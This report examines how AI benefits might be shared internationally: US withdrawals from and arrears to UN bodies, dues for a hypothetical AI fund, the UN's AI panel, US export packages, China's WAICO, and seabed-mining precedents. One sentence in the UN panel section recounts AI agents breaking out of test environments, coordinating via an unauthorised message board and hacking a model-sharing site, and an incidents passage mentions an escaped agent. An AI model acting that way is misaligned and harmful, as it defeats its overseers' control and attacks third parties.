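The administration objects to the cost and purpose of these bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* says many of them promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" that conflict with American sovereignty and economic strength. It also says that taxpayers have spent billions on them "with little return", while the organisations often criticise American policies. The State Department accused the Human Rights Council of anti-American rhetoric, antisemitism and leniency towards repressive governments, according to UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

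Critics in Congress argue that the United States should pay in full and on time to show that it is credible and able to lead. In their view, a country that is absent or behind on its payments will struggle to win the reforms it wants, and China or Russia may fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) records these arguments and those of members who support the exits, some of whom doubt that the United States should fund any UN body.

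Some precedent supports the administration on reform. In the late 1990s the United States owed the UN so much that it was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. Congress offered to pay in return for changes, under a deal named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, and the other members cut the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. But the United States won that reduction by withholding money while it remained a member. It is much harder to see what it gains, apart from saving money, by leaving a body and asking for nothing.

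### Staying in without paying

The United States remains a member of the UN itself but has paid it late or not at all. It paid nothing in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Guterres warned ambassadors in January 2026 of "imminent financial collapse". The United States then made a single payment of $160 million in February. On 4 August the State Department told Congress it planned to pay $850 million, with $725 million for the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some Republicans objected that this was too lenient on the UN, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

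The $725 million arrived in September, with $102 million for peacekeeping. On 30 September the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, a total of $4.26 billion. Part of the peacekeeping debt long predates this administration. The UN charges the United States 26.15% of the peacekeeping budget, but American law has capped payment at 25% since 1994, so the unpaid difference accumulates.

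Experts had warned that the United States could lose its vote in the General Assembly in January 2027 because of its arrears, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. The September payment removed that danger, Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) reported. The threat of losing the vote may therefore have brought the UN several hundred million dollars, though American officials said payment depended on reforms. The threat is limited because it doesn't affect the American veto in the Security Council.

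Other members pay late too. By 13 July 2026, only 120 of the 193 had paid their regular dues for the year in full. China pays in full, but months after the deadline, according to JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026). But the United States owed 73% of all unpaid dues to the regular budget at the end of April.

UN members cut the 2026 budget by 15%, to $3.45 billion, and plan to abolish about 2,900 posts. In June they also changed a rule that had made the shortage worse. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) describes the rule as "Kafkaesque". It required the UN to return unspent money to its members at the end of a budget period, even if some of that money had never arrived. If members owed $100 but paid only $80, and the UN spent all $80, the missing $20 counted as unspent and the UN had to return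 it.

Late payment could damage an AI fund nearly as much as an exit. Cloud computing contracts and university courses run for several years, and a fund could hardly commit to them without knowing when, or whether, a fifth of its income would arrive. After an exit, it would at least know how much income it had lost.

### A worked example

Suppose a $3 billion AI fund charged its members dues on the UN's scale. The United States would owe 22%, or $660 million, China 20% and Japan 6.9%. If the United States left, $2.34 billion would remain, and the other members would each have to pay about 28% more to restore the total.

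| | Everyone pays | United States leaves | United States and China leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money left if nobody fills the gap | $3 billion | $2.34 billion | $1.74 billion |
| Average for each of 92 vulnerable countries | $33 million | $25 million | $19 million |
| Increase needed to fill the gap | None | 28% | 72% |
| China's bill with the gap filled | $600 million | $769 million | None |
| Japan's bill with the gap filled | $207 million | $265 million | $357 million |

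If the states that leave owed a share *x* of the budget, the remaining members' bills must rise by *x*/(1 − *x*) to make up the loss. The increase grows faster than the loss, and bills double when half the budget is lost. If the remaining governments would accept an increase of at most 50%, they could make up the loss of up to a third of the budget. That would be enough to cover the departure of either the United States or China, but not both.

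China's reaction would matter most after an American exit, because China would become the largest payer, with about 26% of the bill. UN members cap any one country's share of the regular budget at 22%, and China could reasonably ask for the same limit. With that cap, China would pay $660 million, and every other member's payment would rise by 34% instead of 28%. If China agreed to pay more than the cap, it would probably want more say over how the fund spent the money.

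These calculations hold only if the fund can charge its remaining members more. If contributions are voluntary, as in the plan for the Global Fund for AI, the shortfall lasts until someone offers to cover it. Even if contributions are assessed, members have to agree to the increase, and their legislatures have to find the money while most large donors are cutting aid.

### What else leaves with the member

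The WHO has lost people as well as money. It cut about a quarter of its staff after the American exit, according to Wiredesk's *US begins process to pay $725m to UN* (2026). Trump also recalled American government employees and contractors working with the WHO, so it lost disease specialists whose salaries it had not paid. Officials lent by a government often bring access to laboratories, data and colleagues at home, as well as their own skills.

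This kind of loss would seriously harm an AI body. Much of the world's experience in building and testing advanced models is in American companies and agencies. The companies could still sell to the fund, and American engineers could still work there. But the US government, which decides who may buy advanced chips, would no longer send officials to the fund's meetings, and the fund would lose contact there with the officials who could resolve a stalled export licence.

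A state that leaves also gives up its vote. The remaining members may find it easier to agree, as they perhaps did on the pandemic agreement, but the rules they adopt can still affect the country that left. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly because the Biden administration wanted a hand in setting global standards there and worried about China's influence in its absence. China's growing share of contributions in the worked example would give a future administration a similar reason to return to an AI fund.

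### How the other members respond

When a large donor leaves an international body, the other members may sincerely support the body and still replace only a small part of the lost money. In May 2025 the WHO's members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, and China pledged $500 million over five years. Germany promised an additional €10 million ($11.4 million), and Switzerland and Sweden offered money beyond their dues even though they were cutting aid elsewhere, according to the Pandora Report (2025). The United States had been giving about $640 million a year in dues and voluntary contributions. Germany's addition was less than 2% of that, and China's pledge was about 16% if spread evenly over the five years.

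The closest precedent for an AI fund may be the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries build up industry. The United States left at the end of 1996, saying UNIDO was ineffective and duplicated the work of others. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganised, and the first results were encouraging (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*). Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised substantial extra contributions.

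The United States never came back, however, and support from other donors weakened. Britain left in 2012, and Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia had followed by 2017. UNIDO still exists, but many of the governments that could most easily pay for it have left. Like an AI fund, it offers rich members little direct benefit in return for their dues.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states rarely leave international bodies in waves. Most exits involve one state and one grievance, but other members become more likely to leave when an economically or politically powerful one does. Argentina announced its departure from the WHO about two weeks after Trump announced the American one. President Milei is an ally of Trump's and had his own complaints about the WHO's handling of the pandemic, so Argentina may have decided to leave because the two governments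 held similar views, not because the United States was leaving.

### Why states leave, and how often they return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports and archives going back to 1914 to find out what usually drives exits. They counted 387 withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations, with no recent increase. By some calculations, governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave. Few of the 66 bodies in Trump's memorandum are formal intergovernmental organisations, so the list adds to the count perhaps as many withdrawals as all countries make in a year or two.

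A state is more likely to withdraw if its preferences have diverged from those of other members, or if it is losing power relative to them and expects to bargain from a weaker position later. Withdrawal is often a last attempt to force change after votes and diplomacy have failed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, because many populist governments stay in and many exits happen under other kinds of government.

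States' motives for withdrawing vary widely. Canada left three organisations, including the UN's tourism body, after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it was short of foreign currency and didn't think membership was worth $550,000 a year. It rejoined once its finances recovered. Japan left the International Whaling Commission after years of failing to get a ban on commercial whaling lifted. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them over military coups, and formed their own alliance.

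Many states that withdraw later rejoin. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share at 40% in their 2024 article and at about half in their 2026 brief. Between 1919 and 2011, the United States left 12 organisations and rejoined six. This is reassuring for a permanent organisation, but a state may return too late to help an AI fund. The United States was out of UNESCO for 19 years the first time and about five the second. The Global Fund's initial programme is meant to take two to four years, so even the shorter absence would outlast it.

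Past withdrawals may also be too hopeful a guide to the present ones. If withdrawal is a bargaining move, the other members can end it by giving the leaver some of what it wants. But Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, has said that his country would leave agencies that "undermine our sovereignty and cannot be reformed", so it does not appear to be seeking concessions from them. Some of these exits will probably last until a different president takes office, whatever the organisations do.

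Leaving also harms the state that withdraws. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue that it damages a country's reputation and its later cooperation with others, because membership had been a way of committing itself to limits on its own actions. Other research they cite found that governments ratify fewer treaties with a state that has recently withdrawn from one. A country that other governments depend on for chips or defence may be able to ignore much of this harm.

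### Which organisations survive

Almost 40% of the international organisations created since 1815 no longer exist, according to *Who gets to live forever?*, CORDIS's summary of an EU-funded research project. Withdrawals seem to explain few of these endings. In a 2024 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, not counting those that another body absorbed or replaced. Neither an ordinary member's exit nor the number of members leaving in the same year made a clear difference to the risk of an organisation dying.

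The exit of a founding member did make a difference. The estimate implies that an organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founder announced that it was leaving. Deaths are so rare that this must rest on very few cases, and some of those organisations may already have been failing, which would make the founder's exit a result of the decline rather than its cause. The finding is still a concern for the UN, the WHO and UNESCO, which the United States helped to found. An AI fund that the United States never joined would not face this risk from a US withdrawal.

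More surprisingly, they report that organisations survived better after an economically powerful member left, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The estimate is extreme, apparently because no organisation died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. Only about 0.7% of organisations die in any year, so with roughly 100 of these exits we would expect fewer than one death even if leaving had no effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that tests over longer periods gave mostly similar results, and they warn against concluding that a powerful state can strengthen a body just by leaving. Powerful states also tend to belong to large, established organisations, which were likely to survive anyway.

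Over the longer run, 51 organisations lost a powerful member, and only five of them ceased to exist. Several of those five managed the trade in a commodity. One was the International Bauxite Association, whose members produced the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, the world's largest producer, with 30% of the bauxite mined, announced its exit in 1991. The association had little purpose without Australia and closed within a few years.

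If the United States withdrew, an AI body that pays for training and connections could continue with less money, as UNIDO did. A body set up to provide the best American models would be in the same position as the bauxite association.

Using a broader definition of death, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of international organisations had died, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report. Small and young organisations were more likely to die, as were those with broad mandates, and shocks such as the world wars killed many. An AI fund would start out small and young, and its mandate could easily become broad, since almost any development project can include some AI. Its founders could keep the mandate narrower by limiting the fund to a few tasks.

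Debre and Dijkstra (2020) compared 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 and found that the size of the secretariat (the permanent staff) was the only significant factor in whether they survived. They argue that organisations with large bureaucracies cope better with outside pressure because staff can look for new donors, propose reforms and keep the work going while governments argue. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments give large staffs to the organisations they value most. Still, the finding suggests that cutting posts, the usual response to losing a donor, is risky. It also makes the fund harder to design, since donors like a small staff and low overheads.

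Survival also doesn't mean that an organisation is still useful. Organisations can go on holding meetings for decades after they have stopped doing much for their members, and researchers call such bodies "zombies". A poor country that was promised computing power gains nothing if the organisation survives but never provides it.

Some of what an organisation has built can still survive its closure. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023) studied 26 major organisations that governments had closed and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over to other bodies in 21 cases. For example, the International Institute of Agriculture partly continued in the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and influenced its design. A failed AI fund could pass its courses, datasets and computing centres to a development bank or a regional body. The courses and datasets would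 last fairly well, but the computers would soon be out of date, and the new owner would have to pay for the electricity.

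## Separate American, Chinese and UN arrangements for spreading AI

Governments haven't agreed on a common framework for sharing AI, so the UN, the United States and China are each building their own arrangement. The UN offers scientific advice and a yearly meeting. The United States helps its companies sell AI abroad, and China has founded an organisation in Shanghai. None of these arrangements requires a frontier AI state to give up a fixed share of its gains, so they are much easier to start than the Global Fund for AI.

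### The UN's panel and its yearly meeting

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every state. Under the resolution, the panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They assess research on the risks and benefits of non-military AI but may not prescribe policies.

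The United States let the resolution pass without a vote, but objected in February 2026 when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, although more than 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nonetheless includes two American experts, as well as two Chinese experts.

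The 117 votes show that the panel is widely accepted, but they are weak evidence of support for sharing AI gains, because voting yes required nothing of a government.

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to the UN's summary (2026), the panel aims to assess AI without undue optimism or pessimism, and AI's potential benefits are enormous if countries introduce it thoughtfully. In September the panel published a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Independent technical advice could help a health ministry choose between an American and a Chinese system, but it wouldn't help the ministry pay for either one.

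The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after months of consultations. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) lists what the first cycle achieved: the process now exists, states have tested its format, and the co-chairs have identified areas of broad agreement. Protecting children from harm by AI was a recurring theme, which nearly every government can support without having to send money abroad.

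The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities. The Center points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all of them will accept. Companies, researchers and campaign groups take part too. The UN Secretariat supports both bodies, so they share the UN's cash problems, including the American arrears.

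In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, according to the Center. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

### The American export programme

The United States treats the spread of AI mainly as an export business. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, through which the government asks companies to form consortia and offer "full-stack" packages. A package includes chips, data-centre equipment and cloud services, AI models, the systems that prepare data for them, security measures, and applications for fields such as farming or health care. Each consortium proposes which countries to sell to and who will own and run the data centres. The government then chooses which proposals to support.

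Foreign governments and companies take part as paying customers rather than members, though American agencies can offer them loans, guarantees, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. If a government borrowed $100 million for a small data centre from an American agency at 5% interest, when a commercial bank would have charged 10%, it would save $5 million in the first year. Only that saving resembles benefit sharing, since the rest of the deal is an ordinary sale.

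In New Delhi in February 2026, the administration offered more help to countries that struggle to buy such a package. It announced a Tech Corps of volunteers within the Peace Corps, which sends Americans to work in developing countries, and backed a new World Bank fund to help pay for adopting AI. It also offered to include partner countries' own technology companies in the packages, which would address a common complaint about buying everything from abroad.

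In return, buyers have to follow American security rules and export controls. The administration also hopes to build a broader alliance. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in the same week as the executive order, offers American technology "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and warns that rivals will meet the demand if the United States doesn't.

Some of the largest deals so far have gone to countries that hardly need help. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. If a chip costs $40,000, the two orders would be worth up to $2.8 billion, nearly as much as the Global Fund for AI is seeking. Few African governments could place an order even a hundredth that size without a grant or a very cheap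 loan.

### Why the United States objects to global governance

On 23 September 2026, France chaired the first UN Security Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should address these risks because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, responded by warning against "global governance".

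Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, and he repeated this position in New Delhi. He argues that AI can't deliver its benefits if bureaucracies control it centrally, and that each country should decide its own rules. The administration also worries that China will use international bodies to promote its own standards, including for surveillance.

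Those are reasonable worries about a world regulator, but they don't apply well to the scientific panel, which can't regulate anything, and they apply even less to paying for computers or training. The United States could reject global rules and still contribute to a common fund. In New Delhi it joined more than 80 other countries, China among them, in endorsing a declaration that included a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. It appears to oppose any arrangement that gives other governments a say over American companies, and an independent fund that decides how to spend American money comes close to that.

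### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that a year later no country had formally announced that it would join. Twenty-nine states then signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more had signed by the end of the month.

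SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists these 37 states. Sixteen are in its Asian group, which includes Russia, 13 are in Africa, five are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three are in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam, but not India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or any member of the European Union. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, repeats a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40% on ordinary population figures, and more than two-fifths of the people in member states live in China.

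The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council may set up working groups and admit observers, and any state can apply to join. WAICO is supposed to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage joint research and open-source projects. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of communications ministries from former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards as a function. Common standards could help a poor country replace one supplier's system with another's. But if the standards follow what Chinese companies already make, switching to an American or European supplier will get harder. SESEC asks whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or adoption of Chinese standards in practice.

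Neither SESEC's account nor RCC's covers how members will divide the costs, how the Council votes, how many countries must approve the agreement before it takes effect, or how a member can leave. These rules matter more to WAICO's future than its stated aims. If China pays for nearly everything, the other members can join cheaply but will have little influence over the budget, and WAICO will depend on China's money as heavily as any organisation the United States has left depended on American money.

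The rules might resemble those of two earlier organisations that China founded. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, votes depend largely on capital, and China holds just over a quarter of the votes. The biggest decisions need three-quarters, so China can block them alone. Britain, France and Germany joined anyway, and the bank has lent widely. The International Organization for Mediation, based in Hong Kong, started much more quickly. Thirty-three states signed its convention in May 2025, and it opened that October after only a few had ratified.

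WAICO hasn't yet begun full operations. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision (Beijing Daily, 2026). China was the first founding member to do so, out of 38 at that point, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The other 37 had signed but still had to complete their approval. Signing was easy for them, and some may wait to see what WAICO offers before approving the agreement.

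The most concrete Chinese promise so far came from President Xi Jinping, who opened the conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If the 134 members of the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN shared the places equally, each would get about 37, or seven a year. Even at $20,000 a place, the programme would cost $100 million. Seven well-trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry, but the offer is modest for a country that wants to lead.

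People's Daily Online's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported Xi as saying that WAICO answers the call of the Global South. China Economic Review describes the organisation as an attempt to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. Its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and António Guterres attended the signing. Whether WAICO supports UN work or competes with it for officials' time and attention will probably depend on Chinese funding.

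### China's draft export controls

While promising to share AI, China also moved to control more of its AI exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

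Under the draft, whether an exporter needs a licence depends partly on how it provides the AI. An exporter would need one to supply a restricted Chinese model for a foreign health ministry to run on its own servers, but not to let the ministry use the same model through a website or an app. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get a simpler licence.

These rules favour online services over models that users run on their own machines, perhaps partly for safety. A supplier can cut off an online service, and a government planning to rely on the next version of a Chinese open-weight model can't be sure that Beijing will license it.

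The draft shows that China, like the United States, wants to decide for itself which technology to share and with whom. The draft is compatible with the promise of training places, and the United States restricts far more, including chips. A WAICO member might ask for automatic licences as a benefit of membership, which would be worth much more than seven training places a year.

### What Washington and Beijing will agree on

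The United States and China have made at least one agreement with each other, a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation places the deal at one of three levels on which AI governance was moving in September 2026, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and UN processes.

Incidents are a promising subject for agreement. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control can attack computers in either country, and a government that mistakes such an attack for a deliberate one might retaliate. Each side gains from avoiding that mistake even if it cares nothing for the other's welfare, so the participation constraint is easy to meet. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar agreement in 1972 on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from provoking or colliding with each other at sea. It did not require either side to disarm, and it remained in force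 after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Washington and Beijing will also endorse statements about sharing, as long as they are not binding. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China as a co-sponsor. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with the United States as a co-sponsor. Neither resolution came with a budget. The Trump administration would be less likely to co-sponsor a Chinese resolution now, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

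An incident agreement is therefore little evidence of whether either country would pay into a common fund. It might make a safety bargain more likely later, if officials on both sides get used to exchanging information. It could also reduce the pressure for a wider agreement, since the two most powerful countries would have dealt with the danger that worries them most without involving other governments.

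The table sets the three arrangements for other countries side by side.

| | UN panel and Dialogue | American AI Exports Program | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | American companies and approved foreign buyers | 38 founding members, most in Asia and Africa |
| What it offers | Scientific advice and a forum | Chips, cloud services, models and applications | Training, matching with suppliers, shared standards |
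| Who pays | The UN, plus donations | Buyers, some with American loans or guarantees | China for the promised training places |
| What it asks in return | Very little | Compliance with American security and export rules | Approval of the agreement; perhaps use of its standards |
| What had come of it by late 2026 | A preliminary report, a brief on agents and a summary of the first session | A system for supporting exports; separately licensed chip sales to the Gulf | Signatures and China's approval |

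### How rivalry can help the recipients

Rival offers may serve poorer countries better than a single fund would, because a country with two suppliers can refuse a bad deal from either. Foreign aid provides some evidence. The economist Diego Hernandez studied World Bank loans to African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that the Bank attached significantly fewer conditions when a country was also receiving Chinese aid. Most governments ask for fewer conditions, but fewer aren't always better for citizens, because some conditions protect against corruption.

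Competition has already made AI cheaper to use. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions in 2025, partly because it is free. Chinese companies have kept releasing large open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. In India, OpenAI gave new users a free year of its cheaper paid plan, and Google made a similar offer through a mobile network. Both companies are American and were competing for customers in a very large market, so their offers had little to do with rivalry between governments, and a small country such as Lesotho can't expect the same.

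Many governments are dealing with both the United States and China. In November 2025, Kazakhstan announced a deal worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia chips, and eight months later it signed the WAICO agreement. Malaysia, Indonesia and Kenya, which all have close economic ties to the United States, have also signed. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that when Ethiopia joined, its technology ministry spoke of its commitment to AI and of stronger global partnerships. This explanation doesn't suggest that Ethiopia was choosing China over the United States.

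### What poorer countries ask for

Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have mostly asked for more control over AI as well as more access to it. In a joint declaration in Kigali in April 2025, African governments included sovereignty among their principles and proposed a $60 billion fund. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy emphasizes African data, languages and skills.

President Lula of Brazil told the New Delhi summit that when a few people control algorithms and digital infrastructure, the result is domination, not innovation. As host, India promoted the charter on diffusion, and it has argued for open models and shared computing. The BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia and South Africa, said in July 2025 that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and South Africa have since joined WAICO, so they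 evidently don't see it as an alternative to the UN.

None of the three arrangements fully meets these requests. An American package may put a data centre in the buyer's country, which gives the buyer more control than a chatbot subscription does, but the buyer still needs American parts and updates. WAICO's members get a seat on its Council, but how much influence that gives them depends on the voting rules. Every country has an equal voice at the UN, but the UN has almost nothing to distribute.

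Public statements also don't always show what governments will accept. For example, a finance minister may praise digital sovereignty at a summit and then choose the cheapest cloud contract.

### When access becomes pressure

The main objection to relying on rival suppliers is that they can make access depend on political loyalty and withdraw it as punishment. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how a state that controls a central point in a network, such as the system banks use to send payments, can cut others off from the whole network. American cloud services and Nvidia's chips are central points of this kind.

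A country's access to American chips already depends partly on its relations with Washington. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen allies could buy almost without limit, most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, and China, Russia and some others could buy practically none. No country in Africa or Latin America was in the top tier. The cap would have made little difference to most of them, since they were unlikely to spend the $1.5 billion that 50,000 chips would cost at $30,000 each.

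The Trump administration scrapped the tiers in May 2025 and has negotiated with countries one at a time. A favoured government may get a better deal this way, and American officials have more room to ask for something in return. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in July 2026, includes the headline "U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict". A country that had stayed neutral in that conflict might reasonably worry about its own chip licences.

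American officials have also discouraged countries from buying Chinese alternatives. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls. About a week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on those chips, and her office withdrew the remarks within a day. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The AI Action Plan recommends responding with tariffs and wider export controls if allies sell China what the United States has restricted.

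China attaches political conditions of its own. When it offered duty-free trade to African countries in 2025, it included 53 of them and left out Eswatini, the only one that recognises Taiwan. WAICO says any state can join, but China is unlikely to welcome the dozen that recognise Taiwan, among them Paraguay and Guatemala. During its trade dispute with the United States in 2025, China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, and factories in other countries ran short too.

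Clear cases of a government cutting off a poorer country's AI services as punishment are hard to find, so much of the worry rests on precedents from other goods and services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by a Russian oil company, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had no part in the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi and got its email back within days. In the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson released American grain to India a little at a time during a drought, partly to change its farm policy and partly because he resented its criticism of the war in Vietnam.

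### Whether a second supplier is enough protection

A second supplier limits the damage if the first cuts off access. Suppose an AI system is worth $40 million a year to a health ministry, and moving to a rival system would take six months and cost $10 million. A cut-off would then cost the ministry $30 million, with $20 million in lost benefits and $10 million for the move. Without a rival, it would lose $40 million every year. The ministry should therefore resist contracts that forbid it to use other suppliers, and keep its data in a form that another system can read.

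A threat to withdraw support is also less believable when a rival is ready to replace it. The political scientist Thad Dunning found that Western aid to African countries was linked to small improvements in democracy after the Cold War, but not during it. He argues that during the Cold War donors couldn't credibly threaten to cut off a government that might turn to the Soviet Union. This suggests that rivalry between donors helps recipient governments more than their citizens, since it often let those governments ignore demands for reform.

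This protection is much weaker for computing power than for models. A ministry can replace an American chatbot with a Chinese open-weight model quite quickly, and may save money. China can't replace Nvidia as easily, because American controls restrict its access to advanced chipmaking machines and its own companies want most of the chips it can make. If the United States denied a country chips, China could offer time on data centres in China, but the country would then depend on an online service that China could switch off.

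Keeping two suppliers also costs more, because officials have to learn both systems and the government has to pay for both contracts. India and Brazil can afford this, but a government with no AI staff may realistically have to choose between one supplier and none, and it would have little to bargain with in Washington or Beijing.

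## Earlier agreements to share profits: seabed minerals, genetic data and company taxes

States have tried before to share the proceeds of activities that a few countries dominate. Over the past six decades, they have negotiated over deep-seabed metals, products developed from genetic data, and taxes on multinational companies. American companies were among the leaders in each case, and the United States has refused to join or has left nearly every agreement that resulted.

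### Metals that belong to everyone

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond any country's control be the common heritage of mankind. He thought an agency in charge of the seabed could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975, most of it for poor countries. Nearly all the companies that knew how to mine there were from the United States, Western Europe and Japan.

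The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned Pardo's idea into law. Its articles 136 and 137, which IMOA's *Article 136* reproduces, bar states and companies from claiming any part of this seabed. All rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and a new body, the International Seabed Authority, acts on mankind's behalf.

A company that wanted to mine had to offer the Authority two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one to the company and keep the other for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine. If the Enterprise couldn't buy mining technology on the open market, private miners had to sell it theirs. Miners would also pay the Authority either a royalty of 5% of the value of their metal, rising to 12% after ten years, or a lower royalty plus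 35% to 70% of their net proceeds.

In 1982 President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He accepted most of it, including its rules on navigation, but objected to the rules on seabed mining, especially the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production, and a procedure that could change the rules without American consent. Most other industrial countries signed the convention but did not ratify it.

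The United States lost little by refusing to join the convention. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the navigation rules and claim the 200-mile economic zone that the convention allows. Other countries largely accepted this, so the United States got much of what it wanted from the treaty without being bound by the part it disliked.

### What the 1994 agreement gave up

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks to meet the industrial countries' objections. The talks became urgent in 1993, when the convention was about to reach the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect. Almost all of these came from developing countries, so the Authority would have opened with hardly any members able to pay for it.

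The result was the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which cites "a growing reliance on market principles" and the wish to bring every state into the convention. It overrides the 1982 seabed rules wherever the two conflict.

| | 1982 rules | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it can't buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise and developing countries look for it on the open market, on commercial terms |
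| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | It starts through joint ventures, and states don't have to finance a mine |
| Production | A ceiling protects countries that mine the same metals on land | No ceiling |
| Payments by miners | Royalties of 5% to 12%, or a lower royalty and a share of proceeds | Rates left to later rules, in line with those for mining on land |
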